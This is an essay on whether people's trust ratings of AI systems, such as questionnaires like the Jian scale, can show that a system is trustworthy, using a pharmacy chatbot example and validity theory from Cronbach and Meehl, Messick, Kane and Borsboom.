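# Whether trust in AI systems should be measured by human ratings

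## How trust in AI came to be measured by asking people

Researchers and companies usually find out whether people trust an AI system by asking them. A user tries the system, reads a statement such as "I can trust this assistant" and picks a number, often from 1 to 7, called a trust rating.

Suppose an online pharmacy runs a chatbot that tells customers which medicines they can safely take together. Customers rate their trust in it at an average of 6 out of 7 in a survey, and the pharmacy starts calling the chatbot trustworthy on its website. The rating may be good evidence that customers feel they can depend on the chatbot's answers, but it is doubtful whether it shows that they are right to. A chatbot that misses one dangerous combination in twenty could get the same rating, because most customers would never learn of the mistake.

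### Trust, trustworthiness and reliance

Most of the vocabulary comes from two definitions of trust that predate today's AI chatbots. *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995) is about colleagues and managers. It defines trust as someone's willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions because they expect the other party to do something that matters to them, whether or not they can monitor or control that party. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) reviews research on people who work with autopilots, plant controllers and similar machines. It defines trust as a person's attitude that an agent will help achieve their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person could be harmed. Research on AI uses this second definition more than any other, according to *To Trust or Distrust AI* (Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues, 2025).

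The definitions place trust at different points between belief and action. Lee and See borrowed a sequence from the psychologists Ajzen and Fishbein, in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour if circumstances allow. Trust defined as a willingness to be vulnerable is close to an intention. Lee and See put trust one step earlier, as an attitude, because intentions and behaviour also depend on workload, self-confidence and many other factors besides trust.

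Both definitions require that the person has something to lose. A customer who takes two medicines on the chatbot's advice risks harm. A survey participant who watches a demonstration for a fixed fee risks almost nothing, so a rating of 6 from that participant is harder to interpret as trust under either definition. Mayer and colleagues also distinguished trust from predictability. A boss who always punishes people for bringing bad news is predictable, but employees will be reluctant to bring that boss bad news.

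Actual trustworthiness consists of the properties of a system that determine whether relying on it for a given task is warranted, such as the share of dangerous combinations the pharmacy's chatbot catches. Perceived trustworthiness is the customer's assessment of those properties, which may be wrong. *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence* (Everett, Claessens and colleagues, 2026), a review of the psychology, stresses that a system can have either without the other.

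The literature often uses "trustworthiness" in two senses. In the tradition that Mayer and colleagues began, it is something the trusting person perceives. Singh and Mayer's *Toward a Scorecard (& Roadmap) for Trustworthy AI Implementations in Organizations* defines it as "the trustor's evaluation of the trustee". Everett and colleagues point out that work in AI ethics tends to treat it as an objective attribute of the system. When a pharmacy's website announces "our chatbot scored 6 for trustworthiness", a reader therefore can't tell whether the pharmacy is reporting people's opinions of the chatbot or claiming that it is safe.

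Reliance is behaviour, such as a customer acting on an AI system's answer. Lee and See hold that trust guides reliance but does not fully determine it. For example, an operator may trust an automatic controller but have no time to switch it on. People can also rely on something without trusting it because, as Singh and Mayer note, they sometimes lack an alternative. A customer with a headache at midnight may have no pharmacist to ring. Everett and colleagues cite a cross-cultural preprint in which people said they trusted AI moral advisers less than human ones, yet revised their judgements about equally after advice from either.

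What designers of automation wanted was appropriate reliance, meaning that people follow a system when it is right and overrule it when it is wrong. Lee and See open with failures in both directions. Pilots who trusted their autopilot did not take manual control while it crashed their Airbus A320. The cruise ship *Royal Majesty* drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground after its navigation system malfunctioned and the crew failed to step in. Some paper-mill operators, on the other hand, rejected automatic controllers and lost the benefits. Lee and See describe the match between trust and capability in three ways:

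- Calibration is the agreement between how trustworthy people think a system is and how trustworthy it is. Too much trust leads to misuse, too little to disuse.
- Resolution is how finely trust separates better systems from worse ones. If an update halves the chatbot's misses and the average rating creeps from 5.9 to 6.0, resolution is poor.
- Specificity is how closely trust follows particular functions and moments. A chatbot may be sound on antibiotics and hopeless on herbal remedies, and customers may trust it equally on both.

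A single average rating of 6 for the whole chatbot is not enough to settle any of these questions. Each requires comparing the rating with a second quantity that the customers cannot provide.

### What people judge when they judge a machine

Mayer and colleagues proposed that people base trust on three perceived qualities: ability, benevolence and integrity. These qualities can vary independently. A mentor may know the business thoroughly and deal honestly with everyone but feel no attachment to a particular junior employee, who would then be unwise to confess mistakes to the mentor. Singh and Mayer give the example of a bank's AI mortgage system that favours married applicants. A married couple who object to such discrimination may judge the system high in benevolence towards them but low in integrity.

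Lee and See took three categories of trust in machines (performance, process and purpose) from earlier experiments by Lee and Neville Moray and matched them to the categories of trust in people.

| Quality in people | Counterpart in machines | For the pharmacy's chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Ability: skill in a particular domain | Performance: what the system does and how consistently it achieves the user's goals | Does it catch dangerous combinations? |
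| Integrity: adherence to principles the trusting person accepts | Process: how the system works, and whether its algorithms suit the situation | Does it check a current drug database? |
| Benevolence: wanting to do the trusting person good, profit aside | Purpose: why designers built it, and whether people use it as they intended | Did the pharmacy build it to protect customers or to sell them more pills? |

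The last row is a loose fit because a chatbot designed to push expensive products, and used as its designers intended, gets a high score for purpose in Lee and See's sense without being benevolent. Everett and colleagues, who note that a system's purpose can be clear but bad, make the same point about a published questionnaire whose "purpose" items ask whether a system was designed for its task. Singh and Mayer address this by judging the organisation and its software together, so that benevolence depends on how well the combination takes people's interests into account.

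Some philosophers argue that trust depends on goodwill or a response to commitments, and that AI has neither, so "trust in AI" can only mean reliance. Everett and colleagues reply that even if this is correct, people may still treat AI as something they can trust, and the evidence is that they do. In one preprint, participants found it natural to say "I trust the AI" and unnatural to say "I trust the moon". This reply seems sufficient for anyone measuring attitudes, though it means accepting that a rating may partly reflect a false belief that the machine has good intentions.

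A rating also depends on the person giving it. Mayer and colleagues' model includes a general propensity to trust, which people carry from one situation to the next. Everett and colleagues report a systematic review covering 62 countries in which average trust in AI ranged from 47.39 in Spain to 79.80 in Malaysia, on a scale from 0 to 100. Sampling or national habits in filling out questionnaires may explain part of that gap, and better AI in Malaysia probably doesn't explain much of it. Trust also depends on people's interests, since they place more trust in a self-driving car that protects them as passengers than in one that protects pedestrians.

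### From an attitude to a number

Nobody can observe trust directly. Psychologists call such an attribute a construct and infer it from indicators, in this case the numbers that respondents tick on a questionnaire. The first trust questionnaires were about trust in other people. Julian Rotter's Interpersonal Trust Scale, from 1967, asked people how much they agreed with statements such as "Parents usually can be relied upon to keep their promises". In the 1970s the engineer Thomas Sheridan suggested that trust might govern how people deal with automation, as it governs how they deal with each other, and laboratory experiments followed. In 2000 Jian, Bisantz and Drury published a 12-item questionnaire on trust in automated systems, the Jian scale, which is still the one AI researchers use most. In 2004 Lee and See concluded from this work that trust "can be measured consistently".

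A measure is reliable when answers agree across items, occasions or raters. The internal consistency of Rotter's scale, the degree to which answers to different items go together, was 0.76, where 1 would be perfect. When people took it twice, seven months apart, the agreement was 0.56. That figure could mean that the scale is noisy or that people's trust had changed, and it is impossible to tell which from the figure alone.

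Construct validity is the degree to which scores support the claim that they reflect the intended construct. Customers who give the pharmacy's chatbot a 6 because it is polite will probably give it a 6 again next week. Their ratings would be reliable, meaning consistent, but they would measure politeness rather than trust. Theorists dispute what it takes to establish validity, but on any account even a perfectly valid trust score measures the customers' attitude, not the chatbot, which is the subject of the pharmacy's claim.

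### Which classifier would you trust?

Machine-learning researchers instead came to study trust through their work on explanations. They had built classifiers (programs that sort inputs into categories) whose workings nobody could understand, and they wanted to show that explanations helped. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, a method for explaining individual predictions. LIME alters an input in many small ways, records how the prediction changes, and fits a simple model to the results. The user sees the words or parts of the image that most affected the prediction.

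In one of their studies, workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, compared two classifiers that sorted newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism". The first was trained on the raw posts and relied on accidental patterns in the data. For example, the word "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, 99% of them in the atheism class. For the second classifier, the researchers had removed many such features by hand. The first classifier was more accurate on held-out newsgroup posts (94.0% against 88.6%) but less accurate on a new collection of web pages about the same two subjects (57.3% against 69.0%).

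The workers inspected six documents with explanations from both classifiers side by side, then chose the classifier they expected to do better in the real world. Ribeiro and colleagues ran four versions with 100 people each, pairing each of two explanation methods with each of two ways of picking the documents. People were good at choosing the better classifier in every version, and did best with LIME and a representative set of documents. Every version included explanations, so the results show which way of explaining worked best but not how well people would have chosen from the predictions alone.

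Their best-known experiment used a deliberately bad classifier. They trained it to tell wolves from huskies on 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did, and it learned to detect snow. Graduate students who had taken a machine-learning course saw ten of its predictions, eight of them correct, and said whether they trusted it to work well in the real world. Then they saw the same pictures with explanations and answered again. The number who trusted the classifier fell from 10 of 27 to 3, and the number who mentioned snow as a possible feature rose from 12 to 25. Because the classifier was bad, the drop in trust counted as a success. But the experiment included no good classifier, so part of the drop could reflect a general suspicion that explanations, or being asked twice, would have raised about any system.

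Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, followed the LIME paper's lead with a method that produces heat maps of the image regions behind a prediction. They compared two image classifiers, VGG-16 and the less accurate AlexNet (79.09 against 69.20 in mean average precision, a standard score for such tasks). They showed 54 Mechanical Turk workers visualisations from both models, using only images that both had classified correctly, and asked which model was more reliable on a scale from −2 to +2. VGG-16 scored 1.00, or "slightly more reliable", with an older type of visualisation and 1.27 with Grad-CAM. People could pick out the more accurate model from the pictures, and Grad-CAM helped a little. The study tested only one pair of models, though, and the result would look the same if people were responding only to tidier heat maps from VGG-16.

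These classifiers are long obsolete, but the design of the studies still matters because each had a right answer, fixed in advance, against which the researchers checked people's judgements. Later papers still claimed to evaluate trust but left out this check. In *Grad-CAM++* (2017), a section on "Evaluating Human Trust" reports a test in which 13 people with no knowledge of deep learning looked at 250 images, each with two heat maps, and picked the map that best described the object. The new method scored 109.69 and Grad-CAM 56.08, with about a third of the images showing no difference, and the paper concludes that the new maps invoke "greater trust in the model". Both sets of maps came from the same VGG-16 network, so any extra trust did not reflect an improvement in the model. *SS-CAM* (2020) repeated the exercise with ten lay subjects and six maps per image, asked which map gave the best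 visual explanation, and again reported people's preference as a gain in trust.

### How common the practice is

Researchers now usually measure trust in AI by asking people. Scharowski and colleagues cite an estimate that 89% of publications measuring it use questionnaires. The estimate comes from *Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (Ueno, Sawa and colleagues, 2022), a review of how researchers model and measure trust in AI, and predates most research on today's chatbots. There is a principled reason for the high share. Scharowski and colleagues argue that if trust is an attitude, a study that records only behaviour has not measured it. Some form of asking is then hard to avoid.

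Researchers have not agreed on what to ask. Ueno and colleagues found no standard approach and judged most of the work under-theorised. *The Value of Measuring Trust in AI* (2022) likewise describes a field with a great many instruments and no shared definition of trust. In *Decoding Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, Aquilino, Di Dio and colleagues (2025) screened 1,283 database records and kept 45 journal articles that measured trust with more than one question. Even among these, definitions and questionnaires varied widely. Their search left out conference papers, a main outlet for computer science. Everett and colleagues tabulate a selection of twelve scales, ranging from 3 to 40 items.

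Many studies use no established scale. *Twenty-Four Years of Empirical Research on Trust in AI* (2023), a review of the literature since its beginnings, found measures borrowed from other fields and single questions written for a particular study. It raises the question of whether "trust" has become just a convenient word that doesn't predict whether people will use an AI system or rely on it appropriately.

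## Deciding what the ratings are meant to show

Before choosing a questionnaire, the pharmacy has to decide what claim an average rating of 6 out of 7 should support. People use trust ratings to support at least four claims, which need different evidence.

| Claim | What it is about | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|---|
| This customer trusts the chatbot | The customer's attitude | Ratings that follow the customer's willingness to depend on the chatbot when something is at stake, and hardly follow mood or habits of filling in forms |
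| This customer judges the chatbot trustworthy | The customer's belief about the chatbot's properties | Questions about those properties, and signs that customers answer from what they believe about them |
| Customers will rely on the chatbot | Future behaviour | Records showing that people who gave higher ratings later acted on its answers more often |
| The chatbot is trustworthy | The chatbot | Its error rate on questions like those customers ask, plus anything else that makes relying on it safe or unsafe |

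Trust and perceived trustworthiness are different, but hard to separate. A customer may believe that the chatbot catches nearly every dangerous combination and still refuse to take a blood thinner on its advice. Everett and colleagues point out that many questionnaires ask about both, mixing questions like "Do you trust ChatGPT?" with "Is ChatGPT reliable?". They doubt that researchers can fully separate the two, or that they should always try, because a favourable assessment of performance can itself be a kind of trust. Still, people's ratings of an AI's ability do not correlate perfectly with their ratings of trust. If the pharmacy only wants to know whether opinion has worsened since last month, a combined score is enough. But it needs separate scores to find out why customers who think the chatbot is accurate still ring the pharmacist.

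Neither score is enough to determine whether customers will use the chatbot, since people who say they trust an AI system may still avoid it because they feel anxious or the risk seems high.

### What makes a score valid

Psychologists worked out how to test such claims in the 1950s, when a committee of the American Psychological Association was deciding what publishers should investigate before releasing a test. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955), written by two of its members, explains the committee's main innovation, construct validity. It notes that a tester sometimes has a criterion, an outcome that settles whether the test works. For example, an employer who gives applicants a block puzzle may care only whether the scores predict good work. The claim that customers will rely on the chatbot can also be tested against a criterion, because the pharmacy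 can wait and see what they do.

No single outcome settles whether customers trust the chatbot. Cronbach and Meehl held that in such cases the tester must state what theory implies about the attribute and check whether the scores behave accordingly. They called the web of expected relations a nomological network. Suppose scores on a test correlate at 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when someone tells them they have failed an exam. That correlation is enough if the tester only wants to predict sweating, but if the tester says the test measures proneness to anxiety, other explanations become relevant, such as that it measures academic ambition. Cronbach and Meehl imagine that the test also correlates at 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of tenseness and at 0.68 with an established anxiety scale, but hardly at all with social class or career aims. These results would make anxiety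 a more likely explanation than ambition.

A trust rating should fall after customers see a chatbot make a serious mistake, and generally trusting people should give somewhat higher ratings. The rating should barely depend on whether the question appears at the top or the bottom of the page.

Samuel Messick, a psychologist at the Educational Testing Service, later extended this into a general theory. In *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995), he argued that validity belongs to the meaning of the scores and the actions people base on them, so calling a questionnaire "validated" makes no sense without saying for what. He named two ways a score can go wrong. Construct underrepresentation means the measure leaves out part of the attribute, as when a trust survey asks only about accuracy and ignores whose interests the chatbot serves. Construct-irrelevant variance means something other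 than the attribute affects the scores.

Whether an influence on ratings is irrelevant depends on what the ratings are meant to show. Suppose a polite tone raises the chatbot's ratings. If politeness makes customers more willing to depend on its answers, the higher rating correctly measures their attitude but is poor evidence about the chatbot. If politeness only makes them feel that a low number would be rude, the higher rating doesn't measure their attitude correctly either. The pharmacy can't tell from the average rating which has happened.

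Michael Kane proposed treating validation as the evaluation of an argument. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), a primer on tests of how well people use AI, sets out his chain of inferences, which for the pharmacy runs roughly as follows:

- Scoring: the 6 records the answer the customer meant to give.
- Generalisation: the customer would give about the same answer to similar questions on another day.
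- Extrapolation: the attitude in the survey is the one the customer has at home, holding two packets of pills.
- Decision: the pharmacy may therefore act on the score, for example by calling the chatbot trustworthy.

The evidence for the first three steps concerns only the customer. The website's claim also needs evidence linking customers' attitudes to the chatbot's error rate, which the survey doesn't provide. More ambitious claims require more support, as Kane puts it, and validating an interpretation of a score does not validate a use of it. Rejecting a use also need not discredit the interpretation. If a regulator makes the pharmacy delete the word "trustworthy", the survey may still be a sound record of what customers think.

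### Borsboom's objection

The Dutch psychometrician Denny Borsboom thinks that this tradition confuses validity with the work of finding out about it. He set out his alternative in his dissertation, *Conceptual Issues in Psychological Measurement*, and then in *The Concept of Validity* (Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden, 2004). On this view, a test is valid for measuring an attribute if and only if the attribute exists and variation in it causes variation in the scores. Validity is therefore a property of the test, which has it or lacks it regardless of what evidence anyone has collected.

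A correlation between trust ratings and accuracy is therefore not enough to show that the ratings measure accuracy. Borsboom notes that height and weight correlate at about 0.80, yet a bathroom scale does not measure height. Trust ratings could likewise correlate with accuracy without measuring it. If careful companies tend to build chatbots that are both accurate and courteous, ratings that depend only on courtesy will still be higher for the more accurate chatbots. But if a courteous chatbot later becomes inaccurate, its ratings will stay high.

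Borsboom also argues that psychology's theories are too loose for nomological networks to pick out one attribute. Many attributes besides intelligence, for example, are associated with more general knowledge and less criminal behaviour. Trust has the same problem. It rises when a system performs well and makes people more willing to use the system, but so do satisfaction, familiarity and mere belief in the system's accuracy. A questionnaire could therefore pass many of Cronbach and Meehl's checks while measuring satisfaction rather than trust.

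The causal definition states what must be true for a test to be valid, but not how researchers can find out whether it is true. *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* (2025), a position paper that applies Borsboom's two conditions to tests of AI systems, concedes that it is hard to show that an unobserved attribute drives the scores. The definition is also permissive. Borsboom doesn't require the attribute to be the only cause of differences in scores, and he leaves the question of how well a test measures to a separate, technical literature. A rating that responds weakly to trust and strongly to mood would therefore count as valid. Anyone who has to act on the rating also needs to know how much of it reflects trust.

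### Applying both views to the four claims

The claim that customers trust the chatbot meets Borsboom's first condition only if that attitude exists. The philosophical objection that machines lack goodwill doesn't rule it out, just as the fact that ghosts don't exist doesn't stop people from fearing them. To test the second condition, researchers could change customers' trust, for instance by showing some of them a documented mistake, and see whether ratings fall. Cronbach and Meehl also recommended such experiments, so the two schools would often run the same study but disagree about what to call the result.

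Testing whether ratings measure perceived trustworthiness requires a narrower experiment. A researcher would change what customers believe about one property, such as whether the chatbot uses a current drug database, and check whether their answers about that property change more than their other answers. If all the answers change together, customers may be reporting a general impression.

If the ratings are meant to show reliance, the dispute hardly matters. Cronbach and Meehl would call this a question of predictive validity, and Borsboom would say the pharmacy is forecasting rather than measuring. Either way, the pharmacy needs a record of what customers do when the stakes are like those it cares about.

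The two views differ most when applied to the claim that the chatbot is trustworthy. On Kane's account, this claim needs the most evidence because it requires the longest chain of inferences. On Borsboom's, the pharmacy must first say what attribute it means. The share of dangerous combinations that the chatbot misses is a definite quantity, but "trustworthiness" as a sum of accuracy, privacy, fairness and so on may not be. Borsboom concludes that when researchers compute socioeconomic status from salary, education and neighbourhood, they construct an index and do not measure anything. Which components to include is then a question of convention and usefulness. An overall trustworthiness score looks similar. If it is, the pharmacy would do better to ask customers, or anyone else, about each component separately.

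Borsboom's second condition is that a higher miss rate would cause lower ratings. The pharmacy could test this by giving each customer one of two chatbots with the same manner, one that misses one dangerous combination in twenty and one that misses one in a thousand. If customers never learn of the misses, the ratings will be the same, so they don't measure the miss rate on any theory. If customers do learn of them, the ratings may differ, and the pharmacy can check how large a difference in safety is needed to change the average rating.

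### The same question about AI benchmarks

Computer scientists took up this theory mainly through work on fairness. *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2021) argues that developers routinely confuse a construct with its operationalisation, the observable thing they use to stand in for it. Its best example comes from American health care, where hospitals used software to find the patients who would benefit most from extra help. The software used the cost of patients' care as a proxy for their need. Black patients had incurred lower costs than white patients with comparable needs because they had less access to care. In one such model, only 18% of the patients selected for extra help were Black.

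The pharmacy's customers don't have access to the correct answers, so their trust ratings, though a tempting proxy for trustworthiness, don't reliably reflect the miss rate. The hospital case had a similar problem, because unequal access to care made cost an unreliable measure of need.

Jacobs and Wallach also warn that measures may agree only because they share an assumption. Scores from COMPAS, a program that estimates a defendant's risk of reoffending, would probably agree with scores from other programs that also treat arrests as a record of crimes. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) argues more generally that agreement among indicators supports validity only if there is an explanation of why they measure the intended property. Two trust questionnaires that agree may both be measuring how fluently the chatbot writes.

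Since 2025 the debate has centred on benchmarks, the standard tests that developers use to compare AI models. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) recommends a framework with four levels. For the pharmacy, the background concept would be everything that people mean by "trust", the systematised concept would be a chosen definition such as Lee and See's, the instrument would be the questionnaire, and the resulting measurements would be the column of sixes and sevens. The paper argues that AI researchers often skip the systematised concept and that many benchmarks are therefore largely useless or misleading. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes a growing call for AI researchers to approach such problems as social scientists do.

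The same criticism applies to performance tests, the obvious alternative to ratings. If the pharmacy gives up its survey and reports that the chatbot scored 94% on a medical benchmark, it still has to show that the benchmark resembles what customers ask, including the misspelled brand names. Using another AI model as the rater doesn't avoid the problem, since *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) raises the same questions of validity about language models that judge other models' output. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) warns that in controlled trials, too, superficial fluency or verbosity can raise scores without any gain in the ability under study. Performance tests do have one advantage when the claim is about the system, since they observe the system itself.

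### The argument against ratings, step by step

The case against using trust ratings as evidence that a system is trustworthy has three premises:

1. Whether to deploy a system depends on how the system behaves.
2. Trust ratings record what people believe or feel about it.
3. Those beliefs and feelings can change while the system stays the same.

From these, critics conclude that trust ratings cannot justify deploying a system.

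The premise about deployment is too narrow, because the decision depends on the people who will use the chatbot as well as on the software. A chatbot that catches every dangerous combination does no good if customers ignore it, and one that pharmacists can use safely may be dangerous for customers who don't know that two brands contain the same drug. Ratings can therefore inform the decision as evidence about whether customers will accept the chatbot, though they don't establish whether customers would be right to accept it.

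Ratings record beliefs, but a belief can be good evidence about the thing rated, depending on how the rater formed it. Messick counted judgements of objects, such as the quality of artistic products, among the scores to which his principles apply. A pharmacist who compares 500 of the chatbot's answers with a reference book and then gives it a 6 is also reporting a belief, and the pharmacy should take that rating seriously.

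There is good evidence that people's beliefs about a system can change while the system stays the same. In the wolf-and-husky experiment by Ribeiro and colleagues, students lost trust in a classifier that had not changed. *Whether to trust* (Frame, Coulthard and colleagues, 2024) cites an earlier review of how physical form affects trust. The review found that, for the same level of machine intelligence, people's stated trust in robots starts higher and declines with experience, while their trust in AI embedded in other products starts lower and grows.

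But the fact that a measure can change does not discredit it. The students who stopped trusting the wolf detector had learned something true about it. The argument needs a stronger premise, that ratings also change for reasons unrelated to trustworthiness and that the ratings alone don't reveal when this has happened. With that premise, the argument shows that ratings are evidence of trustworthiness only when combined with evidence that these raters, with the information they had, could tell a better system from a worse one. It doesn't show that ratings should be ignored.

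### Two objections

Some qualities are partly a matter of perception. If the pharmacy wants its chatbot to make customers feel respected, the customers are the final authority on whether it does. *A Formal Account of Trustworthiness* (Bisconti, Aquilino and colleagues, 2024) goes further, arguing that trustworthiness itself includes both a system's capabilities and observers' perceptions of it, such as how transparent it seems and how much human oversight it seems to have.

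The objection is correct about feeling respected, for which a rating is the best evidence available, but it applies to few of the properties that make a medical chatbot safe. Customers can feel respected by software that passes their prescriptions to an advertiser. If perceptions counted as part of trustworthiness, the pharmacy could make its chatbot more trustworthy merely by adding a photograph of a pharmacist who doesn't check anything. It seems better to report perceptions and capabilities separately, so that readers can see when they differ.

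The other objection is that expert judgement is sometimes the only evidence available. For a rare combination of three drugs, there may be no trial, only specialists' opinions. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* mentions a 2016 evaluation of a diagnostic system in which the reference standard came from ophthalmologists. On this view, it is inconsistent to dismiss ratings here if experts' opinions can define the right answer in that evaluation.

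Cronbach and Meehl discuss a similar case, in which researchers want to know whether patients who count the dots while copying a figure are compulsively rigid. The researchers check the test against the ratings of a psychiatrist, who has rated one easy-going patient as rigid partly because he leaned over to straighten a crooked desk blotter. Cronbach and Meehl remark that counting dots may be as good or poor a sign of rigidity as straightening blotters. The psychiatrist's rating is another fallible indicator, and it isn't better than the test just because researchers call it the criterion.

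Human judgment can still be a starting point. People first judged temperature by touch, and they accepted the mercury thermometer partly because it agreed with touch. It then proved more consistent and fitted a theory of heat, and eventually people used it to correct their sense of touch. Alfred Binet's intelligence test also began by agreeing with teachers' judgments. Specialists' ratings of the chatbot's answers on rare drug combinations could serve until better evidence arrives, provided that the pharmacy asks them whether each answer is correct and records their reasons. Asking them how much they trust the chatbot would leave out most of what they know.

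### Whether trust is worth measuring at all

In *Trust Is Not a Virtue* (*Ergonomics in Design*, 2024), Matthew Bolton, an engineer who studies how people work with machines, argues that trust is too ill-defined and too dependent on context to be a goal for designers. Researchers have used the word for a belief, an expectation, an attitude, an intention, a behaviour and a personality trait. If the pharmacy told its engineers to increase trust, they could do so by improving the database, making the chatbot sound more confident or recruiting more trusting customers.

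Validity theory supports the complaint about definitions. Cronbach and Meehl held that public validation is impossible unless the users of a construct accept substantially the same network of laws defining it. If one researcher takes "aggressiveness" to mean assaulting people and another includes repressed hostility, evidence that convinces the second that a test works may convince the first that it fails. This is a reason to state a definition and keep to it. Jacobs and Wallach recommend the same for fairness, which people also understand in conflicting ways, and they don't propose to stop measuring it. Context-dependence calls for a similar remedy. The pharmacy can ask about antibiotics and herbal remedies separately, and check whether results from one group of customers hold for another.

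Bolton's argument about goals is stronger. More trust is an improvement only when people trust a system less than it deserves, so it is a mistake to tell designers to maximise trust, however it is defined. Other contributors to the same journal share some of his dissatisfaction but keep the concept of trust. *Trusting as an Emergent* (2024) rejects the idea that designers can build trust into a system and treats trusting as something that emerges. *Systemic Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that researchers examine trust too narrowly and should use more naturalistic methods, which would mean observing the pharmacy's customers at home as well as surveying them.

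Even with an agreed definition, surveys might not measure what they are meant to. Frame and colleagues distinguish three kinds of trust. Declared trust is the trust people say they have. Demonstrated trust is the trust they show by taking a risk. Trust is deserved when the risk was worth taking because the technology was trustworthy for that use. They argue that surveys capture only declared trust, because respondents report what they are conscious of and willing to disclose, which leaves out automatic reactions and biases.

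They tried out alternative measures in a three-month pilot with ten healthy adults aged 40 to 55 who wanted to sleep better. Two models ranked possible changes in habits for each person, such as drinking less coffee or getting more daylight. One followed rules that sleep experts had approved, and the other was a machine-learning model trained on the participant's own data. Participants saw both rankings and chose what to change. Frame and colleagues then computed three indices:

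- The intention index divides the average priority that the machine-learning model gave to a participant's choices by the average priority that the rules gave them. A value above 1 means that the participant leaned towards machine learning. Two participants scored above 1.
- The follow-through index repeats the calculation but sets a choice's scores to zero if the participant did no better on it in the last week than before the programme. Now three scored above 1.
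- The deserved-trust index relates the priorities of people's choices to how much their sleep improved. For total sleep time, the machine-learning priorities accounted for 58% of the variation in improvement at the stage of intentions and 76% after follow-through.

These measures avoid asking people how they feel, but they have other problems. One participant scored 0.25 for intentions, and 0 for follow-through after failing to keep up a relaxation routine, the only choice that the machine-learning model had favoured. People abandon relaxation routines for many reasons besides distrust of an algorithm. Another participant said while planning the changes, "I don't need a sleep coach; I need a life coach". The deserved-trust figures are also very uncertain. With ten people, a result of 76% is compatible with a true figure from about 30% to 94%. Those who managed to change their habits may also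 have slept better for other reasons, including the placebo effect that Frame and colleagues acknowledge.

Frame and colleagues say that their indices do not measure trust as an attitude. They are right that surveys don't observe this attitude directly either, but surveys may still be able to measure it. Cronbach and Meehl developed construct validation for attributes that can't be observed directly. A partly guarded or mistaken answer can still carry information about trust, and behaviour is also an imperfect indicator of it.

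The main reason to keep measuring trust, despite these doubts, is that misplaced trust is dangerous. The pilots in Lee and See's example who let their autopilot crash an Airbus trusted it too much, and an airline that never asks how far its pilots trust the autopilot will struggle to spot the next crew likely to make that mistake. Where the pharmacy can count how often customers accept wrong answers, it should certainly do so. Someone who shares Bolton's doubts could argue that these counts are enough, because the hazard is wrong reliance. But the counts may arrive only after someone has taken the pills, and they don't show why customers accepted the answers. A customer who followed bad advice at midnight may have overestimated the chatbot, in which case the pharmacy would need to correct expectations, or may have had nobody else to ask, in which case it would need to staff a telephone line.

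This defence works only if the pharmacy can learn something from the ratings that it couldn't learn from simpler questions. It could ask customers how many of every 100 dangerous combinations they think the chatbot would catch. If the average answer is 99 and the chatbot catches 95, the pharmacy learns that customers expect one miss in a hundred when there are five, which it couldn't learn from a rating of 6 out of 7.

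## Choosing a questionnaire and reading what its items ask

A trust questionnaire usually combines statements about the customer's own attitude, the chatbot, the company behind it, and what the customer plans to do. Researchers often average all the answers and call the result trust. If the pharmacy's customers average 6 out of 7, the pharmacy has to read the statements to find out what the customers agreed with.

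### How researchers built the Jian scale

In *Foundations for an Empirically Determined Scale of Trust in Automated Systems* (1998), Jian, Bisantz and colleagues describe how they developed the scale. They objected that earlier questionnaires were based on theorists' ideas about what trust consists of, and that nobody had checked whether trust in machines resembles trust in people. They wanted to start from how people use words about trust.

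The researchers took 138 words from earlier questionnaires, dictionaries and thesauri. Seven graduate students of linguistics or English marked each word as positively related, negatively related or unrelated to trust. The students also described trust and distrust in their own words, which supplied further candidates. The researchers dropped ambiguous words, such as "assertion", and words that most of the students considered unrelated to trust, which left 96. For continuity with earlier research, they kept words from existing questionnaires even if the students thought them unrelated to trust, as with "familiarity".

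Next, 120 university students rated how closely each of the 96 words was related to trust or distrust. Separate groups rated the words for trust in general, trust between people and trust in automated systems. Words that scored high for trust tended to score low for distrust, with correlations of −0.95 or −0.96, so Jian and colleagues concluded that trust and distrust are opposites. But this finding is about the meanings of words, and a customer can still trust a chatbot's knowledge of drugs while distrusting its product recommendations.

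In the last step, participants judged how similar the words were, two at a time. A cluster analysis used these judgments to sort the words into 12 groups, and the researchers wrote a statement for each group.

Reviewers for the HRI Scale Database, a George Mason University catalogue of questionnaires about robots and automation, judged that the Jian scale meets six of the 13 guidelines they check. They point out that participants rated words, while the finished scale consists of statements. The developers did not report how they turned the words into statements, and it is unclear whether they ever tested the statements. The clusters behind the statements also seem to match those for trust between people, even though the scale is meant to measure trust in machines.

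Others have since tested the Jian scale's statements. In *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence* (2025), 270 people each read about a self-driving car, a virtual assistant or a medical app that performed either well or badly. Scores were 1.6 to 1.9 standard deviations higher for the systems that performed well. In a second study, which varied the systems' integrity, the differences were 1.5 to 2.5 standard deviations. Scores on the scale therefore depend on what people learn about a system, despite the gaps in the scale's construction. But the descriptions differed so much that almost any question about whether people approved of the system might have shown similar differences.

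### What the 12 items ask

Respondents rate each statement from 1 ("not at all") to 7 ("extremely"). The 12 statements fall into three groups:

- Four are about the respondent's attitude: being suspicious of the system's intent, action or output, being wary of it, being confident in it, and being able to trust it.
- Seven are about the system: whether it is deceptive, behaves in an underhanded manner, will have a harmful outcome, provides security, has integrity, is dependable and is reliable.
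- One is about experience: "I am familiar with the system".

To get a single score, researchers reverse the scores on the five unfavourable items and average all 12. Most of that average therefore reflects perceived trustworthiness. *Measurement of Trust in Automation* (Kohn, de Visser and colleagues, 2021), a review of 30 ways to measure trust, also classifies the scale as covering both trust and perceived trustworthiness.

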